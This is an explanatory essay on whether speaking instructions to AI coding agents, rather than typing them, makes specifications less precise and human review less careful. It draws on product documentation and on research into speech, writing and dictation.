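# Whether speaking to AI agents makes instructions less precise and human review less careful

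## How spoken instructions reach an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, such as changing code or sending email, with limited supervision. For most of the short history of such systems, people typed the task into a box. During 2026 the makers of the main coding agents added ways to speak it instead. The obvious attraction is speed: according to *Voice-Driven Development* (2026), a survey of the voice features in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, people speak at about 150 words a minute and type at about 40. (Those figures come from the blog of Spokenly, a dictation app, which has a reason to like them.)

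People who speak their instructions may state them less exactly than people who type, and may then review the results less carefully. This would hardly matter with a chatbot, because a person who gets a poor answer to a vague question can ask again, but an agent acts on the instruction. Even in its "Ask for approval" mode, OpenAI's Codex can edit files in the current workspace and run routine local commands without asking. It asks only before using the internet or going outside the workspace. An agent can therefore change files based on an incomplete instruction before anyone has reread it.

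### Dictation, rewriting and live conversation

Speech reaches an agent through plain dictation, dictation with automatic rewriting, or a live voice session. Product names don't reliably indicate which of these a tool offers. Replit's *Voice Mode* is dictation into a chat box, while Anthropic uses "voice mode" for a two-way conversation.

In plain dictation, speech recognition software produces a transcript of the words it recognizes and puts it where typed text would go. OpenAI's *Voice Dictation* describes the usual arrangement, in which a model transcribes the audio and the user can edit the text before sending it. The agent receives only the text. A transcript is an edited voice prompt if the speaker corrects it before sending, and an unedited voice prompt otherwise.

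In automatic rewriting, a language model tidies or shortens the transcript before it reaches the agent. Google's *Here's how to use intelligent dictation in Gemini for macOS* (2026) describes a feature that lets a person speak into any window on the desktop. The software removes the "ums", accounts for corrections made mid-sentence and inserts polished text at the cursor. GitHub's *Use voice input with Copilot CLI* describes an editable transcript and an optional command, /refine, which removes false starts and repetitions, applies the speaker's self-corrections, fixes grammar and groups related points. OpenWhispr, a dictation tool, uses a separate model for cleanup, and users can turn cleanup off to get the recognition model's unedited transcript.

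Some of these operations are safer than others. AssemblyAI, a speech-recognition company, sorts the messiness of speech into six kinds and treats four of them as mechanical to clean up. It calls the other two, self-corrections and sentences the speaker lets trail off, judgment calls. That seems right, because choosing between two versions of a sentence requires interpreting what the speaker meant, and deleting an "um" does not.

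In a live voice session, the user talks to an agent that answers aloud. GPT-Live, which OpenAI launched in July 2026, can listen and speak at the same time, and it passes complex work to a second model in the background. According to *Voice-Driven Development*, such systems process sound directly, so the voice model receives emphasis and hesitation that a transcript would lose. This could help with precision, since a doubtful tone suggests that the user hasn't settled on an instruction. But it is unclear whether the voice model passes that doubt on to the model that does the work.

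Users in a voice conversation also have no written prompt to read over before the AI responds. ChatGPT adds a transcript to the chat after the conversation, but OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Voice* warns that these transcripts "are not verbatim records". The page recommends dictation to anyone who wants to review and edit a prompt before sending it.

### What the coding tools offer

*Voice-Driven Development* dates dictation in Codex to 26 February 2026. The user held down the space bar and spoke, and the words appeared in the prompt box. Live conversation followed on 23 July in the ChatGPT desktop app, and it works with Codex. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT Voice so you can have ongoing conversations* that a user can start several streams of work from one conversation and keep talking while agents carry them out. Earlier that month, OpenAI had put Codex's weekly users at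 five million.

Codex also runs in a terminal, the text-only window programmers use to control a computer. The terminal version's configuration had included a conversational setting since March, and on 18 September release 0.155.0 added "experimental /voice conversations with live transcripts". The developer Clement Levallois, who quoted the release note on the blog nocodefunctions, tried the feature for an hour and found that the work had shifted from typing commands to discussing things with a colleague.

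Grok Build, a terminal coding agent from Elon Musk's company xAI, entered early beta in May 2026 and gained dictation in July. Cursor, a rival coding tool, added live calls on 6 November. Cursor's *Voice Chat with Agents* (2026) distinguishes these calls from the tool's dictation, which earlier releases had called Voice Mode. Dictation puts text in the chat input, whereas in a call one agent listens, replies and hands the coding work to another. By early December, Cursor had been renamed Grok Build, according to DevOps.com's *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build* (2026).

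Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, takes dictation but answers in writing. The command /voice turns on dictation in the terminal, according to Anthropic's documentation. Anthropic's *How to choose between voice mode and dictation* lists dictation for Chat, Cowork and Code, but two-way voice mode for Chat alone. Çelebi (2026), in *Anthropic rolls out new Voice Mode for Claude Code assistant*, reported in March that about 5% of users already had voice commands in the terminal, yet Levallois mistakenly believed in September that there were none. Much of the confusion comes from the March feature's name, "Voice Mode".

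### One task from speech to result

The manager of a small wholesale firm might say to an agent with access to the firm's database, "clean up the old customer records, but not the ones still in dispute." She means something more specific than she says. She wants the agent to delete every customer who has ordered nothing since the end of 2020, except those with a contested invoice that is still open.

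Some of this is lost while she composes the sentence. "Clean up" could mean delete, archive, or merge duplicates. "Old" has no date attached, and might refer to the record or to the last order. Specification precision is how far an instruction settles what counts as a correct result, including its limits and exceptions. Of all the states in which the agent might leave the database, the instruction makes some right and some wrong, and it is more precise the fewer it leaves undecided. Underspecification means leaving open a choice that matters to the person, so that the agent must guess. The choice between deleting and archiving matters to the manager, so leaving it open counts as underspecification, but she doesn't care in what order the agent goes through the records.

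She could have typed the same sentence, and many people type similar ones, so the claim about voice has to be that people say such things more often than they write them. Anthropic's guide encourages the habit a little by recommending dictation for "a long, messy request" on the grounds that Claude can follow rough phrasing.

Recognition can then change the words. The standard measure is the word error rate, which counts the words wrongly replaced (S), dropped (D) or added (I) in a transcript and divides by the number of words spoken (N):

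word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose the software gets one of the manager's thirteen words wrong, writing "note" where she said "not". The word error rate is about 7.7%, and the agent now has a grammatical instruction to include the disputed records in the clean-up and make a note of them. Dropping "the" before "old" would have produced the same error rate but done no harm, so we can tell little about the damage from a word error rate unless we also know which words were wrong. The "note" version is about as precise as the original but gives the wrong instruction, and a more careful speaker would not have prevented the error. Anthropic tunes Claude Code's dictation for programming vocabulary and supplies the project's name as a hint, which should help with "OAuth" but has no obvious bearing on "not".

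A tool that rewrites what the user said can also lose information. Suppose the manager had corrected a date by saying "before 2020, no, sorry, 2021". The rewrite should keep 2021, but a bad one keeps 2020 and removes the stumble that might have made a reader check the date. Shortening can change the meaning too, since "still in dispute" easily becomes "disputed", which includes quarrels the firm settled years ago. The handover in a live session may raise the same problem. Cursor does not explain whether the voice agent passes the user's own words to the coding agent or paraphrases them, and the user may never see a paraphrase.

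Finally, the agent has to match the words to the database. It finds a column labeled "disputed" and relies on it, although the accounts department stopped filling it in two years ago. The agent would have made the same mistake if the instruction had been worded as carefully as a typed one and transcribed perfectly.

### Where a person can check

Below, "review" means a person checking the transcript, the agent's plan or its finished work. These checks catch different problems.

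If the manager read the transcript, she would notice "note" in place of "not". She would be much less likely to notice that "old" is vague, because the transcript matches what she said and she already knows what she meant. Her settings determine whether she can read the transcript before it is sent. By default, Claude Code inserts it and waits for her to press Enter. In tap mode, or with the autoSubmit setting on, it sends the prompt as soon as the recording ends, provided the transcript has at least three words. The minimum guards against accidental taps, and her thirteen-word instruction exceeds it.

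The plan makes the agent's guesses visible. Devicebase's *Introducing Grok Build* (2026), a copy of xAI's announcement, describes a plan mode in which the user can approve the plan, comment on single steps or rewrite it entirely before anything runs. In the manager's case, a usable plan would read something like "delete 4,312 customers with no order since 31 December 2020, except where the disputed column is set". She may notice that the number looks too high or that the column is out of date, and she can correct the date. But users have to choose to work this way, and they can approve an action without reading a plan. On the web and on phones, OpenAI requires users of ChatGPT Voice to approve actions with on-screen controls and does not accept a spoken yes. This brings them back to the screen, though perhaps only long enough to press the button.

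That leaves the finished work to review. Grok Build shows each code change as a diff, which marks what the agent added and removed. The manager's equivalent would be a list of deleted customers. She would have to notice a name that should not be there, and without a backup it would be too late to restore that customer's record.

People who speak their instructions to an agent can still read the results. OpenAI Academy's *How Codex voice mode helps Jeremy Rose keep coding with less pain* (2026) profiles an engineer on the Codex app who has a repetitive stress injury. Rose gives instructions by voice and reads the results on screen, because audio is hard to scan. This is OpenAI's account of one of its own engineers, so it shows that people can work this way, but not how many do. Other people want to hear the results as well. *Voice-First Agent Supervision*, a request on Cursor's user forum,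 describes the ideal as going for a walk with a headset on, hearing the implementation plan read out and answering "Continue with option B." Cursor's calls already partly work this way, usually giving short spoken updates instead of the full written reply.

Eventually the manager signs off on the result. Sign-off means that a responsible person accepts a document or result as final, and it looks the same whether it follows an hour of review or none. An error that remains after review and sign-off is a surviving error. Here, that would be a missing record for a customer with an open dispute.

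### Three claims in one question

The suspicion about voice is that speakers set vaguer goals, that they check the agent's work less carefully, and that more errors remain. People tend to treat these three claims as one, but any one of them could be true while the others are false.

A vague spoken goal can become precise during a live session. If a manager's first sentence leaves a date unclear, the agent may ask which date she means, or she may see the date in the plan and change it. OpenAI's *Using voice* recommends guiding a task this way, with a few short follow-ups, so the specification in a live session is really the whole conversation. A test that scored only her first sentence would understate how precise she had been by the end. *Voice-Driven Development* concludes that voice is good for directing agents but poor for specifying exactly what they should do. That conclusion concerns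 only goals, and it rests on a practitioner's judgment, not measurement.

Human review can also become less careful even when instructions stay precise. Someone could dictate an instruction as exact as any typed one, let the tool send it unread, and never open the result. If the agent happened to do the job correctly, the result would contain no errors, and the lapse would be visible only in how that person worked.

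Speaking can let more errors through review even when goals are just as precise and people are just as careful. The number that get through is the number made multiplied by the share that reviewers miss. Suppose, with made-up figures, that 100 typed tasks produce 10 errors and reviewers catch 80% of them, so 2 get through. If misheard words raise the 10 errors to 15 and reviewers still catch 80%, 3 get through. But if reviewers distrust transcripts enough to catch 90% of the 15, only 1.5 get through on average, which is better than typing. If speaking is so easy that a manager delegates twice as many tasks, twice as many errors get through even at the same rate per task, and comparing one spoken task with one typed task would not show the increase.

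## Three positions on instructing agents by voice

Some people think that speaking to AI agents makes instructions vaguer and human review less careful. Others think it makes instructions better, because people say more than they would bother to type. A third view is that whether people speak or type matters much less than whether someone reads and corrects the text before the agent acts on it.

### Speaking gets in the way of thinking

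In *The Limits of Speech Recognition*, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman (2000) argued that speech is a poor way to operate a computer while solving a problem. Speaking and listening use working memory, the limited store for information people are currently using. Problem solving uses it too, so someone who speaks to a computer has less of it left for the problem. Moving the hands relies on other parts of the brain, so people can type and think at once. Shneiderman adds that speech is hard to review or edit because it vanishes as soon as it is spoken.

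He and his students came across the effect by accident in 1993. They had 16 people give a word processor spoken commands, such as "page down" and "boldface", in 18 tasks. Voice made most tasks 12–30% faster. But one task required people to memorize mathematical symbols, give the "page down" command and retype the symbols. The voice users had more trouble with this than the mouse users and kept scrolling back to look at the symbols.

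This is quite different from dictating a prompt, because the words "page down" had nothing to do with the symbols, whereas someone dictating to an agent is talking about what she is thinking about. Shneiderman's more relevant evidence comes from evaluators of an IBM dictation program, who noticed that typists can "hone their words while their fingers output an earlier version". They suspected that people dictating find it harder to express one thought while developing the next. He also cites a 1999 study of commercial dictation software in which composing took everyone longer than copying, but the difference was larger for people who spoke.

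The psychologists Clark and Brennan (1991) came to a related worry by studying grounding, the process by which people in conversation make sure they understand each other. *Grounding in communication* lists eight properties that a medium may have. It may let two people share a place, see each other, hear each other, receive messages as they are produced, send and receive at the same time, and keep their turns in order. It may also let them look at a message again (reviewability) and let the sender revise it privately before sending it (revisability). Email and letters have only the last two properties, which telephone calls lack.

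In conversation, a speaker who pauses for too long may also seem to have finished, so people put sentences together quickly, use simpler constructions and accept "less than perfect utterances". A letter writer can spend ten minutes on a sentence because the reader doesn't see the pause.

Spoken instructions to agents fall at different points on this scale. Dictation that waits for the Enter key is like email, because the user can reread and change the text. Dictation that sends automatically is more like an answering machine, because the message remains available but the speaker can't revise it. A live voice session is closest to a telephone call, and the speaker feels the same pressure not to pause. The prodfolks newsletter, for people who work on software products, reports in *prompt engineers are yappers* that ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode sends on a pause, and that users "keep losing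 their train of thought mid-prompt".

The comparison with conversation can make the case against voice stronger than Shneiderman made it. Rough utterances do little harm between people because the listener helps repair them. Brennan, in *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, adds that people confirm their understanding in smaller pieces when they talk than when they write letters or email. A long dictated prompt is one large piece. If the speaker sends it unread and the agent starts work immediately, she has spoken as she would in conversation, but no listener has asked what she meant and she hasn't reread her words as a writer would.

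Students have given similar reasons. Riegel, Pădurean and colleagues (2026), in *Say What?*, let students in an introductory programming course in Auckland type or speak their prompts, then asked them about both. In 250 of the comments, the researchers counted 44 favorable remarks about typing as an aid to planning and thinking, and one unfavorable. For voice, they counted 6 favorable and 17 unfavorable. One student wrote, "I am not bottlenecked by my typing speed, but rather, my thought speed." This student had to work out a spoken prompt in advance, but could think while typing and go back to fix the start of a sentence. All 12 remarks about revising spoken prompts were negative. But nearly nine in ten students only ever typed, so many were probably describing what they expected of voice.

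The argument that speakers also review an agent's work less carefully is much less developed. Shneiderman's point about review concerns words that people say or hear, but an agent's plan or changed files usually appear on a screen. The argument holds only if speakers also stop looking at the screen, or if giving imprecise instructions makes them check the work less carefully. Either could be true, but neither Shneiderman nor Clark and Brennan argue that it is.

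### Typing makes people leave things out

The case for voice starts with the details that short prompts leave out. *Being a Long Prompter*, a post from the University of Washington's programming languages and software engineering group (UW PLSE), asks the reader to imagine agents writing longer and longer programs from prompts that stay the same length. The agent has to supply the extra details. Some of them matter to nobody, such as which of two equivalent constructions a function uses. Others matter to the person prompting, who left them out because they were too much trouble to write or because she hadn't yet realized that she cared about them.

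The author sorts the contents of a prompt into core requirements, background and implementation details. Requirements should be as detailed as possible. Background tells the agent why the person wants the result, which helps it guess well about anything the requirements don't cover. Implementation details are often unnecessary but usually harmless, and someone who trims them to save effort may also trim requirements and background. People trim more when expressing themselves is slow, so the author concludes that a fast way of giving instructions produces better specifications, even if it also produces a lot of repetition.

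The post ends with an unedited transcript as an example. The author maintains a program that finds when subtitles appear and disappear in a video, and wants it to handle subtitles that appear one letter at a time. The program does not treat two frames as the same subtitle if one has much more text than the other. In the spoken prompt, the author asks the agent to allow the later frame to have much more text than the earlier one, because the text is growing, but not the reverse. This exception is fairly exact and comes with a reason. The author then admits to having forgotten the middle steps of the program, and tells the agent to work them out in the same way. One of these steps appears as "sobo detection", presumably a mistranscription of Sobel, a standard method for finding edges in images.

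The wholesale manager who asked for a clean-up of old customer records might have benefited from talking for longer, though only by adding things she already knew. In two minutes she could have explained why the old records were a nuisance, and perhaps mentioned that the accounts department no longer fills in the "disputed" column.

Andrej Karpathy (2026), an AI researcher, recommended instructing AI models by voice in a post that drew about three million views. When a model needs more detail than he wants to type, he talks for about ten minutes in no particular order. He finds that models make sense of this well and need less correction afterwards. The programmer and teacher maxicontieri adds in *AI Coding Tip 018* that explaining a problem aloud sometimes solves it. He recommends voice for high-level requests and design, but not for precise syntax, and says people must still review the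 AI's output before accepting it.

One reviewer's testimony for voice suggests that typing can make people check an agent's proposals less carefully. nurguteszeug's *Wispr Flow* (2026), a product review on a German recommendation site, describes planning sessions in which an agent asks more than 70 questions and suggests answers to each. The reviewer often wanted a blend of two options with an extra constraint, but accepted option A with one keystroke rather than type the five sentences needed to explain this. After switching to dictation, the reviewer spent ten seconds explaining what was wrong with the options instead.

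That review ends with a referral link to Wispr Flow, and much of the case for voice comes from sources with a commercial interest in it. Wispr Flow and Willow Voice sell dictation software, and prodfolks offers readers a promotional code for Wispr Flow. Their examples tend to favor voice. In Wispr Flow's *Better prompts for better AI results*, the typed prompt is a bare request for a blog post about productivity, while the spoken one specifies the audience, tone, length and story, all of which anyone could have typed. Willow Voice's *How Developers Write Better AI Prompts by Voice in April 2026* (2026) asserts that developers include constraints and past decisions when they speak and never when they type, which is plainly too strong.

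The speed advantage of speech also depends on how fast a person types. Willow Voice repeats the usual figure of 40 typed words a minute, while maxicontieri puts it at 80, which cuts the advantage from nearly fourfold to less than double. A fast typist has less reason to leave things out. Clark and Brennan, who had no commercial interest in dictation software, support the general point that people use more words to get something done when they talk than when they type, and more words the faster they type. But more words don't necessarily make an instruction more precise, because the extra ones may repeat or contradict what was already specified.

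### Which channel takes more working memory

Shneiderman holds that speaking uses up working memory that typing leaves free. People who favor voice can cite research on writing for the opposite claim, that typing takes up working memory a speaker could devote to the content. This claim is associated with the psychologist Ronald Kellogg, though his own position is more qualified.

*Working Memory in Written Composition* (Kellogg, Whiteford and colleagues, 2013) reviews the evidence for a model that Kellogg proposed in 1996. In the model, planning ideas, turning them into sentences and reviewing the result all draw on the same limited attention. Handwriting and typing also use some of it, but very little for practiced adults. Young children, who still have to think about forming letters, have much less left for planning. So the model supports the claim about typing mainly for people who type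 badly.

In *Competition for Working Memory among Writing Processes*, Kellogg (2001) had college students compose texts by hand or on a word processor while responding to sounds. Faster responses indicated more spare attention. Handwriting, which the students had presumably practiced more, left more attention free, and this helped reviewing more than planning. If this holds generally, people who use an awkward input method, whether they type poorly or are unused to dictating, mostly lose the attention they would have used to reread their own words. The experiment probably tells us little about keyboards themselves, because students now have far more practice with them.

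Hayes and Chenoweth (2006), in *Is Working Memory Involved in the Transcribing and Editing of Texts?*, challenged the idea that typing makes no demands on verbal memory. Twenty people copied six texts from one window to another. While copying three of the texts, they also did a task that blocks inner speech, usually by having people repeat an irrelevant word. They copied those three more slowly and made more errors. Typing therefore seems to involve inner speech. But copying also involves reading, which Kellogg's model already assumes uses verbal memory, so the typing itself may not have caused the slowdown and errors.

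Shneiderman's claim that people can think while their hands are busy has some support. Olive and Kellogg measured how much people's responses to sounds slowed while they copied a text by hand and while they composed one. Responses slowed more when people composed as they wrote than when they only copied. They were evidently thinking ahead while writing, but doing both at once took more attention.

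The larger problem for Shneiderman is that his model compares speaking with pointing and clicking, which doesn't require a sentence as typing a prompt does. According to Kellogg and colleagues, turning ideas into written sentences itself occupies verbal working memory, so typists face at least part of the memory load that Shneiderman attributes to speech. But typists can stop, look at the half-finished sentence on the screen and carry on without having to remember how it began.

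There is some evidence that speaking both helps and harms. Kellogg (2007), in *Are Written and Spoken Recall of Text Equivalent?*, had students read or hear a story and then retell it in speech or in writing. Those who spoke recalled more of its statements accurately but also introduced more major distortions. If people instruct agents in the way they retell stories, a spoken prompt would contain more of what the agent needs than a typed one, but also more errors. It is far from certain that the finding carries over, because the students had a text to remember and the writers worked by hand, which is slower than typing.

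*To Write or Not to Write* also found mixed results. Its 192 participants solved word-association puzzles equally well in speech and in writing. The spoken group then did better on a surprise recall task, while the written group did better on the Cognitive Reflection Task, whose questions have tempting wrong answers. Both abilities are useful for instructing an agent, because a person has to remember what to mention and notice when the obvious wording is wrong.

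Both sides are probably right about different people. A slow typist with a lot to explain will probably say more by voice, while a fast typist who thinks by rearranging sentences has little to gain. Practice in dictating may matter as much as practice in typing, a question John Gould studied in dictation experiments at IBM long before AI agents existed.

They may also be right about different tasks. Explaining a project's history takes many words but little thought, because the speaker already knows it. Deciding which customers to delete takes much more thought, even though the instruction is short. Pike (2026) makes a similar distinction in *Building for Voice In, Visuals Out*, although he works on a voice agent himself. He says voice is excellent for thoughts that are not yet in order, but using a computer well will always require more precise inputs too. This distinction doesn't fit everyone,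 though. One of the Auckland students reported thinking more about what the code needed to do when speaking than when writing.

### Correcting the text matters more than the channel

An agent that works from dictation does the same work whether someone spoke or typed the text. On this view, the main concern is whether anyone corrects the text before the agent acts. Prodfolks advises "Talk > see > edit > send" and prefers Claude Code's dictation to voice modes that send when the speaker pauses. It cites the Auckland experiment, in which students who edited their spoken prompts did not do significantly worse than students who typed.

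People who hold the other two positions accept much of this. Shneiderman expected dictation to suit those who want to "quickly record some ideas for later review and keyboard refinement". Before the Washington author lets an agent write code, the agent studies the existing code and turns the author's spoken ramble into an engineering guide, usually of more than 500 lines. The author then revises the guide until it is right. When the finished program has a big problem, the author usually finds that the guide was incomplete.

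But the Washington author and prodfolks correct different texts. Someone who follows prodfolks corrects the transcript, which contains her own words. The Washington author corrects the agent's restatement of the instructions, and Karpathy also relies on the model's "echo" of what he said. A restatement can expose the agent's guesses, as a plan does, but it can also omit something the person said, and they can notice the omission only if they remember saying it.

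Editing also takes time. In prodfolks's estimate, three minutes of talking and two of cleaning up replace fifteen minutes of typing. Three minutes of speech is about 450 words, and reading them once at an ordinary 240 words a minute takes nearly all of the two minutes allowed for cleaning up. The people who gain most from voice because they say the most also have the most to check. A ten-minute ramble of 1,500 words would take more than six minutes just to read.

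People can also miss problems in their own writing when they read it. Kellogg and colleagues suggest that they read it less attentively because they have already planned and phrased it. Some people also want more from writing than a correct text. The developer Jerry Liu, quoted by prodfolks, stopped rambling to models because he felt he was "getting progressively dumber at writing". He now reads the model's output and types condensed points himself.

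The claim that editing matters and the channel doesn't also has a logical gap, because the channel may affect whether people edit. The Auckland students felt that if they had to correct a spoken prompt by keyboard, they might as well type the whole thing. Those who do speak their prompts may be the ones who would rather not use the keyboard at all. In a live voice session, there is no prompt to edit.

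### Where the positions disagree

People on both sides expect speakers to use more words, so counting words can't settle whether people specify less when they speak. The relevant measure is underspecification, or how many choices an instruction leaves open. Shneiderman's argument implies that speakers leave more choices open, and the Washington author's implies that they leave fewer. An experiment could easily miss the second effect, because the case for voice depends on what people can be bothered to type on an ordinary working day, and volunteers asked for complete instructions may take more trouble than they would at work.

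**Whether models handle spoken instructions worse than typed ones.** Karpathy thinks that models cope very well with disordered speech. Willow Voice has good reason to agree, but warns that a prompt can fail when software transcribes the name of the programming tool Prisma as "prism". A model may be able to put a rambling instruction in order and guess a misspelled name from its context, but it has much less information for inferring an exception that the speaker forgot to mention.

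The positions on whether speakers check less rest on little more than anecdote. The nurguteszeug reviewer paid more attention to an agent's proposals after starting to speak, while the user on Cursor's forum wanted to listen to a plan and approve it on a walk. They differ both in how they give instructions and in how they receive the agent's output. Pike discusses a pattern that Karpathy favors, "voice in, visuals out", in which people speak to the machine and look at what it produces. A study that compared typing and reading with speaking and listening could not show which of the two changes affected how carefully people checked.

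**Can design repair the loss?** Shneiderman attributes the main limit to human memory, so more accurate speech recognition would not remove it, but a tool could still let people talk first and think about the wording afterwards. Clark and Brennan attribute the difficulties to the medium, which designers can change. A tool can ignore pauses, hold the text until the user presses Enter, or repeat an instruction back before acting on it. Getting people to use these chances to revise is harder. The Auckland platform showed students every transcript before they sent it, yet on the three main problems they sent more than half of their first spoken prompts unedited. Some students may have read the transcript and found nothing to change.

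## How composing aloud differs from composing in writing

Whether speakers leave more choices open than writers do may depend on what else they have to attend to while composing. In *Should Computers Write Spoken Language?*, the linguist Wallace Chafe says that people speak in short bursts, or idea units, of about two seconds or six words each. They usually pause between these units and tend to join them with "and" instead of building one clause into another. Chafe calls speech fragmented and writing integrated, and he mentions the hypothesis that producing a steady flow of units leaves speakers too little attention for elaborate sentences. Writing is much slower but, after the first grade, doesn't demand much attention, so writers have time to spare and often use it to work on sentence structure.

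Chafe also calls speech "involved" and writing "detached", because a speaker usually has a listener who can confirm, contradict or ask questions, while a writer has to produce something that will be defensible when somebody reads it later in another place.

His essay in fforum, a University of Michigan journal for writing teachers, pairs spoken and written examples from the same person. One person said, apparently about a course, "It's just a seminar. It's tangential to reality." The same person wrote of "George Eliot's failure to accomplish her self-proclaimed goal of writing realistic novels", a single phrase that covers a goal, Eliot's announcement of it and her failure to reach it. In another pair, someone tells a listener "You heard that I fainted in the shower", but in writing discusses how to gather data without distorting it and mentions no particular person.

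Chafe adds that speakers try ideas out without worrying much about whether they are true, and often say "I think" and "probably". Writers expect critical readers, so they sound more certain. Spoken instructions could therefore give an agent better or worse information than written ones. A manager who says "I think it was 2020" tells the agent that the date may be wrong. A manager who is writing might look the date up, or might write 2020 and leave out the doubt.

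The wholesale manager's instruction fits Chafe's description well. She produced two idea units, "Clean up the old customer records" (six words) and "but not the ones still in dispute" (seven), with the exception added at the end. Fragmented speech can still be fairly precise, as in "Delete customers who haven't ordered since 2020. Keep anyone with an open contested invoice." The danger is that the relation between the fragments can be unclear. If she says "delete the old ones, not the disputed ones, and the Hamburg ones too", the agent has to guess whether to delete or keep the Hamburg records. People write ambiguous sentences like this too, but they have a better chance of noticing the problem.

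Rewriting a written message as speech can change its meaning, as an example from Chafe shows. His terminal had displayed a message that a command called netlpr "now sets the ownership of net queue files correctly", so that two other commands would remove and list those files. He rewrote this as a friendly exchange in short units, in which the terminal says that netlpr will "show you who owns net queue files". The new version replaces setting the ownership with showing it, and leaves out that the command has changed and that the other two commands depend on the change. Chafe invented the exchange to illustrate a style, so it isn't evidence about real speakers, but he lost the message's main point even though he had the written sentence in front of him.

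English grammar allows a speaker to state an exact exception with a date in it. Leech (2000), in *Grammars of Spoken English*, reviewed research on large collections of transcribed speech and argued that speakers and writers use the same basic grammar, though speakers tend towards simpler and looser constructions. Biber and Gray (2011) summarize the usual explanation for why speakers are often less exact, which is that pronouns and vague expressions are common in conversation and people generally don't need to elaborate what they are referring to. The manager's bookkeeper may well know which records she means by "the old ones", but an agent that has just opened the database lacks that background.

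### Separating speech from the occasion for it

The problem with Chafe's pairs is that topic and formality change along with the medium. The same person called a seminar tangential to reality while chatting and wrote about George Eliot in literary criticism. If that person had lectured on Eliot and texted a friend about the seminar, the contrast might well have gone the other way.

The linguist Douglas Biber made this objection to the research in general. *The Development of Speaking/Writing Variability in Narratives of Non-Native English Speakers* (Haynes, 1992) recounts how Biber collected six common generalizations about speech and writing, including that writing is more detached and that people plan it more deliberately. He argued that nobody had substantiated them, because the studies behind them had not controlled the context. Chafe had already conceded part of this by describing his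 features as tendencies that grow stronger towards the extremes, with literary talk and conversational writing in between.

Biber instead started without assuming any overall difference between speech and writing. He counted 41 linguistic features, such as contractions and yes/no questions, in 587 texts of 16 types, about a million and a half words. He then used factor analysis, a statistical method, to find which features tend to occur together. The resulting groups gave him three scales: how interactive or edited a text is, how abstract or tied to a situation it is, and how far it reports events from elsewhere. He found that speech and writing differ in their positions on these continuous scales, and that no single scale was enough to describe the differences.

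Haynes controlled the context more directly by asking people about their most frightening experience, recording the answer, and having them write down the same story two or three weeks later. The 164 narratives came from native English speakers and from learners at three levels. Speech and writing still differed, so a change of topic can't explain all of the difference. As the learners' English improved, their speech and writing came to differ in ways more like the native speakers'. People evidently learn to adapt their language to speech or writing, which suggests that they could also learn how to talk to an agent.

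But all of these scales measure style. An instruction full of nouns and subordinate clauses would score as edited writing on Biber's scales even if it left out a necessary date, and a chatty one might include every important detail. Evidence that speech is looser or more interactive therefore doesn't show that speakers specify less.

### Letters, dictated and written

John Gould's experiments at IBM, which began in the 1970s, measured how long people took to compose and how good the result was. People new to dictation learned in a few hours to dictate one-page letters about as fast and about as well as they wrote them, though they underestimated how well they were doing.

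Gould then gave the same tasks to eight business executives who had dictated for years. They dictated 20–65% faster than they wrote, well short of the 500% that the maximum speeds of speech and handwriting would allow. Compared with the novices, the executives dictated routine letters about 20% faster and complex letters no faster. They also wrote both kinds a little more slowly than the novices, which accounts for part of the gap between their dictating and writing speeds. Gould concluded that composing is the fundamental skill and that the method matters much less.

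In a later series of eight experiments, twelve people wrote some letters and spoke others. Speaking took 35–75% of the time that writing did, and the written and spoken letters were rated about equally effective. Speaking may have saved more time than dictating had in earlier experiments because someone who dictates has to think about how the words will look on a page. In the last three experiments, participants could choose their method, and they did not always choose the one they had said they would. This mismatch and the novices' low opinion of their own dictation are reasons not to rely too heavily on what people report about voice, including the Auckland students' comments on their prompts.

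The finding that matters most for precision is about planning. It took roughly two thirds of composition time whether people wrote or spoke, and however complex the letter was. Gould stressed that this was a constant ratio and not a constant amount, which has a consequence that is easy to miss. If T is the total time, then

planning time = 2/3 × T

and anything that shortens T shortens planning in the same proportion. Suppose a letter takes 12 minutes to write, of which 8 go on planning. If speaking takes 75% of the time, the spoken letter takes 9 minutes, with 6 for planning. At 35%, it takes 4.2 minutes, with 2.8 for planning. The speaker has therefore planned for between 2 and 5.2 minutes less than the writer.

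The 35% figure is possible only if people who speak also plan for less time. If they needed the same 8 minutes to work out what to say, speaking would take at least 67% of the writing time, even if the words came out instantly.

It is less clear that they lose anything by it. Writers may not need all of those 8 minutes, and may use some of them just to hold a thought in mind while they write it down. The equal ratings fit this reading. But research on working memory suggests that people can also plan while the pen is moving, which timing the pauses would miss. If so, the writers' advantage in thinking time was even larger than the ratio implies. Chafe thinks spare time lets writers restructure and revise, so on his account, having less of it should lower quality somewhat, but Gould's letters don't show this.

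Gould's results also don't apply to every tool. In *Experiments with a Full-Speed Speech-Driven Word Processor* (Murray, Arnott and colleagues, 1990), people composed by voice on a simulated speech-recognition machine with only primitive editing commands. They composed 7.9 words a minute, slower than Gould's participants on a similar simulation, even though the transcription was faster. All of them rated the system as worse than writing. Only 38% of the words they spoke appeared in the final document, and the rest were presumably commands and discarded wording. An unedited voice prompt would still include the wording that a speaker would have discarded while editing.

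### Ten minutes with an AI interviewer

Gould's participants were composing for people, but in the experiment reported in *AI Conversational Interviewing* (Wuttke, Lang and colleagues, 2026), language models interviewed people in Germany about migration policy. The researchers assigned 317 respondents to a spoken interview and 376 to a typed one, and let another 346 choose.

The people who spoke used about 609 words each on average, and those who typed used about 300. A few very long typed interviews raise the typed average, and the medians, 556 and 222, are further apart. The median interview lasted just under ten minutes in both groups. Gould's letter writers had a fixed task and finished it sooner when they spoke. These respondents had an interviewer who kept asking questions, and those who spoke used two and a half times as many words as those who typed in about the same time. Someone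 dictating to an agent could finish sooner if she stops when the instruction seems complete, or say more if she continues as things occur to her.

Sentences were shorter by voice, averaging 17.9 words against 29.3 by text, but a minority who typed extremely long sentences account for most of that gap. The median respondent averaged 17.3 words a sentence by voice and 19.0 by text, so sentence length supports Chafe less strongly than the overall averages suggest. Sentence length in a transcript also depends on where a person or software put the full stops. Standard readability formulas scored the spoken sentences as simpler, and that gap persists for the median respondent, at 61 by voice against 49 by text on a scale where higher means easier.

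These results give some support to the view that typing makes people leave things out. After about the tenth turn, typed answers got steadily shorter, much more so than spoken ones, which Wuttke and colleagues attribute to fatigue. They also think that typing led people to elaborate more deeply and make more effort, though sentence structure and vocabulary are a rather indirect measure of depth. The researchers divided the transcripts into about 16,000 units of information and sorted them by topic and type of argument, which measures content much more directly, but they used the units to compare supporters of different political parties, not speakers with typists. We therefore don't know whether people who spoke, and said twice as much, also raised twice as many considerations.

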